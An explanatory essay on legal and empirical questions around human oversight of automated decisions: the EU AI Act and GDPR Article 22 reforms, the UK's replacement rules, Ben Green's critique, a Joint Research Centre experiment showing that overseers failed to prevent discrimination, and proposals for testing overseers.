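Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the Council's final adoption to June 29, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says the changes have been in force since July. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI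 built into regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and the British alternative

The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill, which is not yet law. Lawyers disagree about when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automation isn't necessary if a bank employee could have made the decision. The Commission's version would have allowed the bank to automate the decision anyway. It would also have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

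EDRi, a digital rights group, warns in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that this could make automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. The group welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because the draft left Article 22 unchanged.

The Council's later drafts took a middle position. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A further draft from May (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the wording about a person's right.

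The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that, so the current Article 22 still applies.

Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further by replacing Article 22 through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without needing one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider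 how far the decision depends on profiling when they assess whether human involvement is meaningful.

A British lender can therefore let a score decide and review only the cases that people dispute. This saves staff time but protects only those who object. Most people in the Robodebt pilots never responded, so a right to review on request may leave many mistakes uncorrected. American rules for Medicare Advantage insurers are stricter, because they require a clinician to reassess the patient before the insurer ends care.

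### Ben Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green, an American technology policy researcher, thinks many laws of this kind rest on a false assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries and made two criticisms.

The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They often fail to notice a model's mistakes, and they override correct outputs. The research on bail judges and on people working with AI supports this, although the Allegheny County call screeners did better.

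Green's second criticism is that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency that faces complaints about an unreliable algorithm can answer that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that person. Ineffective oversight may therefore be worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm.

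Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

### Testing overseers for discrimination

The EU's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

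The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation.

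The number of overrides provides little information. Suppose, for example, that 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, and a biased system recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Three overseers each handle the same applications.

| Overseer | Recommendations reversed | Men chosen | Women chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 of 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Reverses a random fifth | 40 of 200 | 56 | 44 |
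| Favours men | 36 of 200 | 66 | 34 |

The third overseer reverses 30% of the recommendations that go against men or in favour of women, and 10% of the others. This overseer intervenes about as often as the second, but widens the gap between men and women from 20 to 32. The second overseer narrows the gap to 12 without noticing any bias. If the system were fair, the second overseer would still reverse a fifth of its correct recommendations.

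The Joint Research Centre's result is strong evidence that professional experience alone doesn't make someone a good overseer. It is weaker evidence about oversight under the AI Act, since the participants were in an experiment and the Act requires overseers to have suitable training. Someone who sees one recommendation at a time may also be unable to tell that a system treats women worse, because that usually becomes clear only from many decisions. An analyst with the full records is better placed to find it.

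### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human oversight can accept this evidence and still argue for better oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and co-authors set out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power to change the outcome, access to relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Participants who put their company's interests first seem to have failed the last condition, and better screens or a stop button wouldn't fix that.

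The AI Act also requires safeguards besides human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality and meet accuracy standards. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a system. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, which is fairly close to the first stage of Green's proposal. But a description isn't evidence that the oversight works, and the organisation sends its results to a regulator without needing public approval.

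People may also deserve a hearing even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Someone with payslips that disprove a debt needs an official who can read them and cancel the debt. Green's evidence is mostly about people who monitor a model's output, so it applies less to officials who hear new facts from the person affected. These are good reasons to keep Article 22's right to contest a decision, but not to assume that an overseer will catch a system's other mistakes.

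Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable for that second task, and a bank could meet much of it before December 2027. The bank could give its overseers 1,000 old applications, put wrong scores on 100 of them, and count how many wrong recommendations and how many right ones the overseers reverse. To pass, the overseers would have to correct more recommendations than they spoiled.
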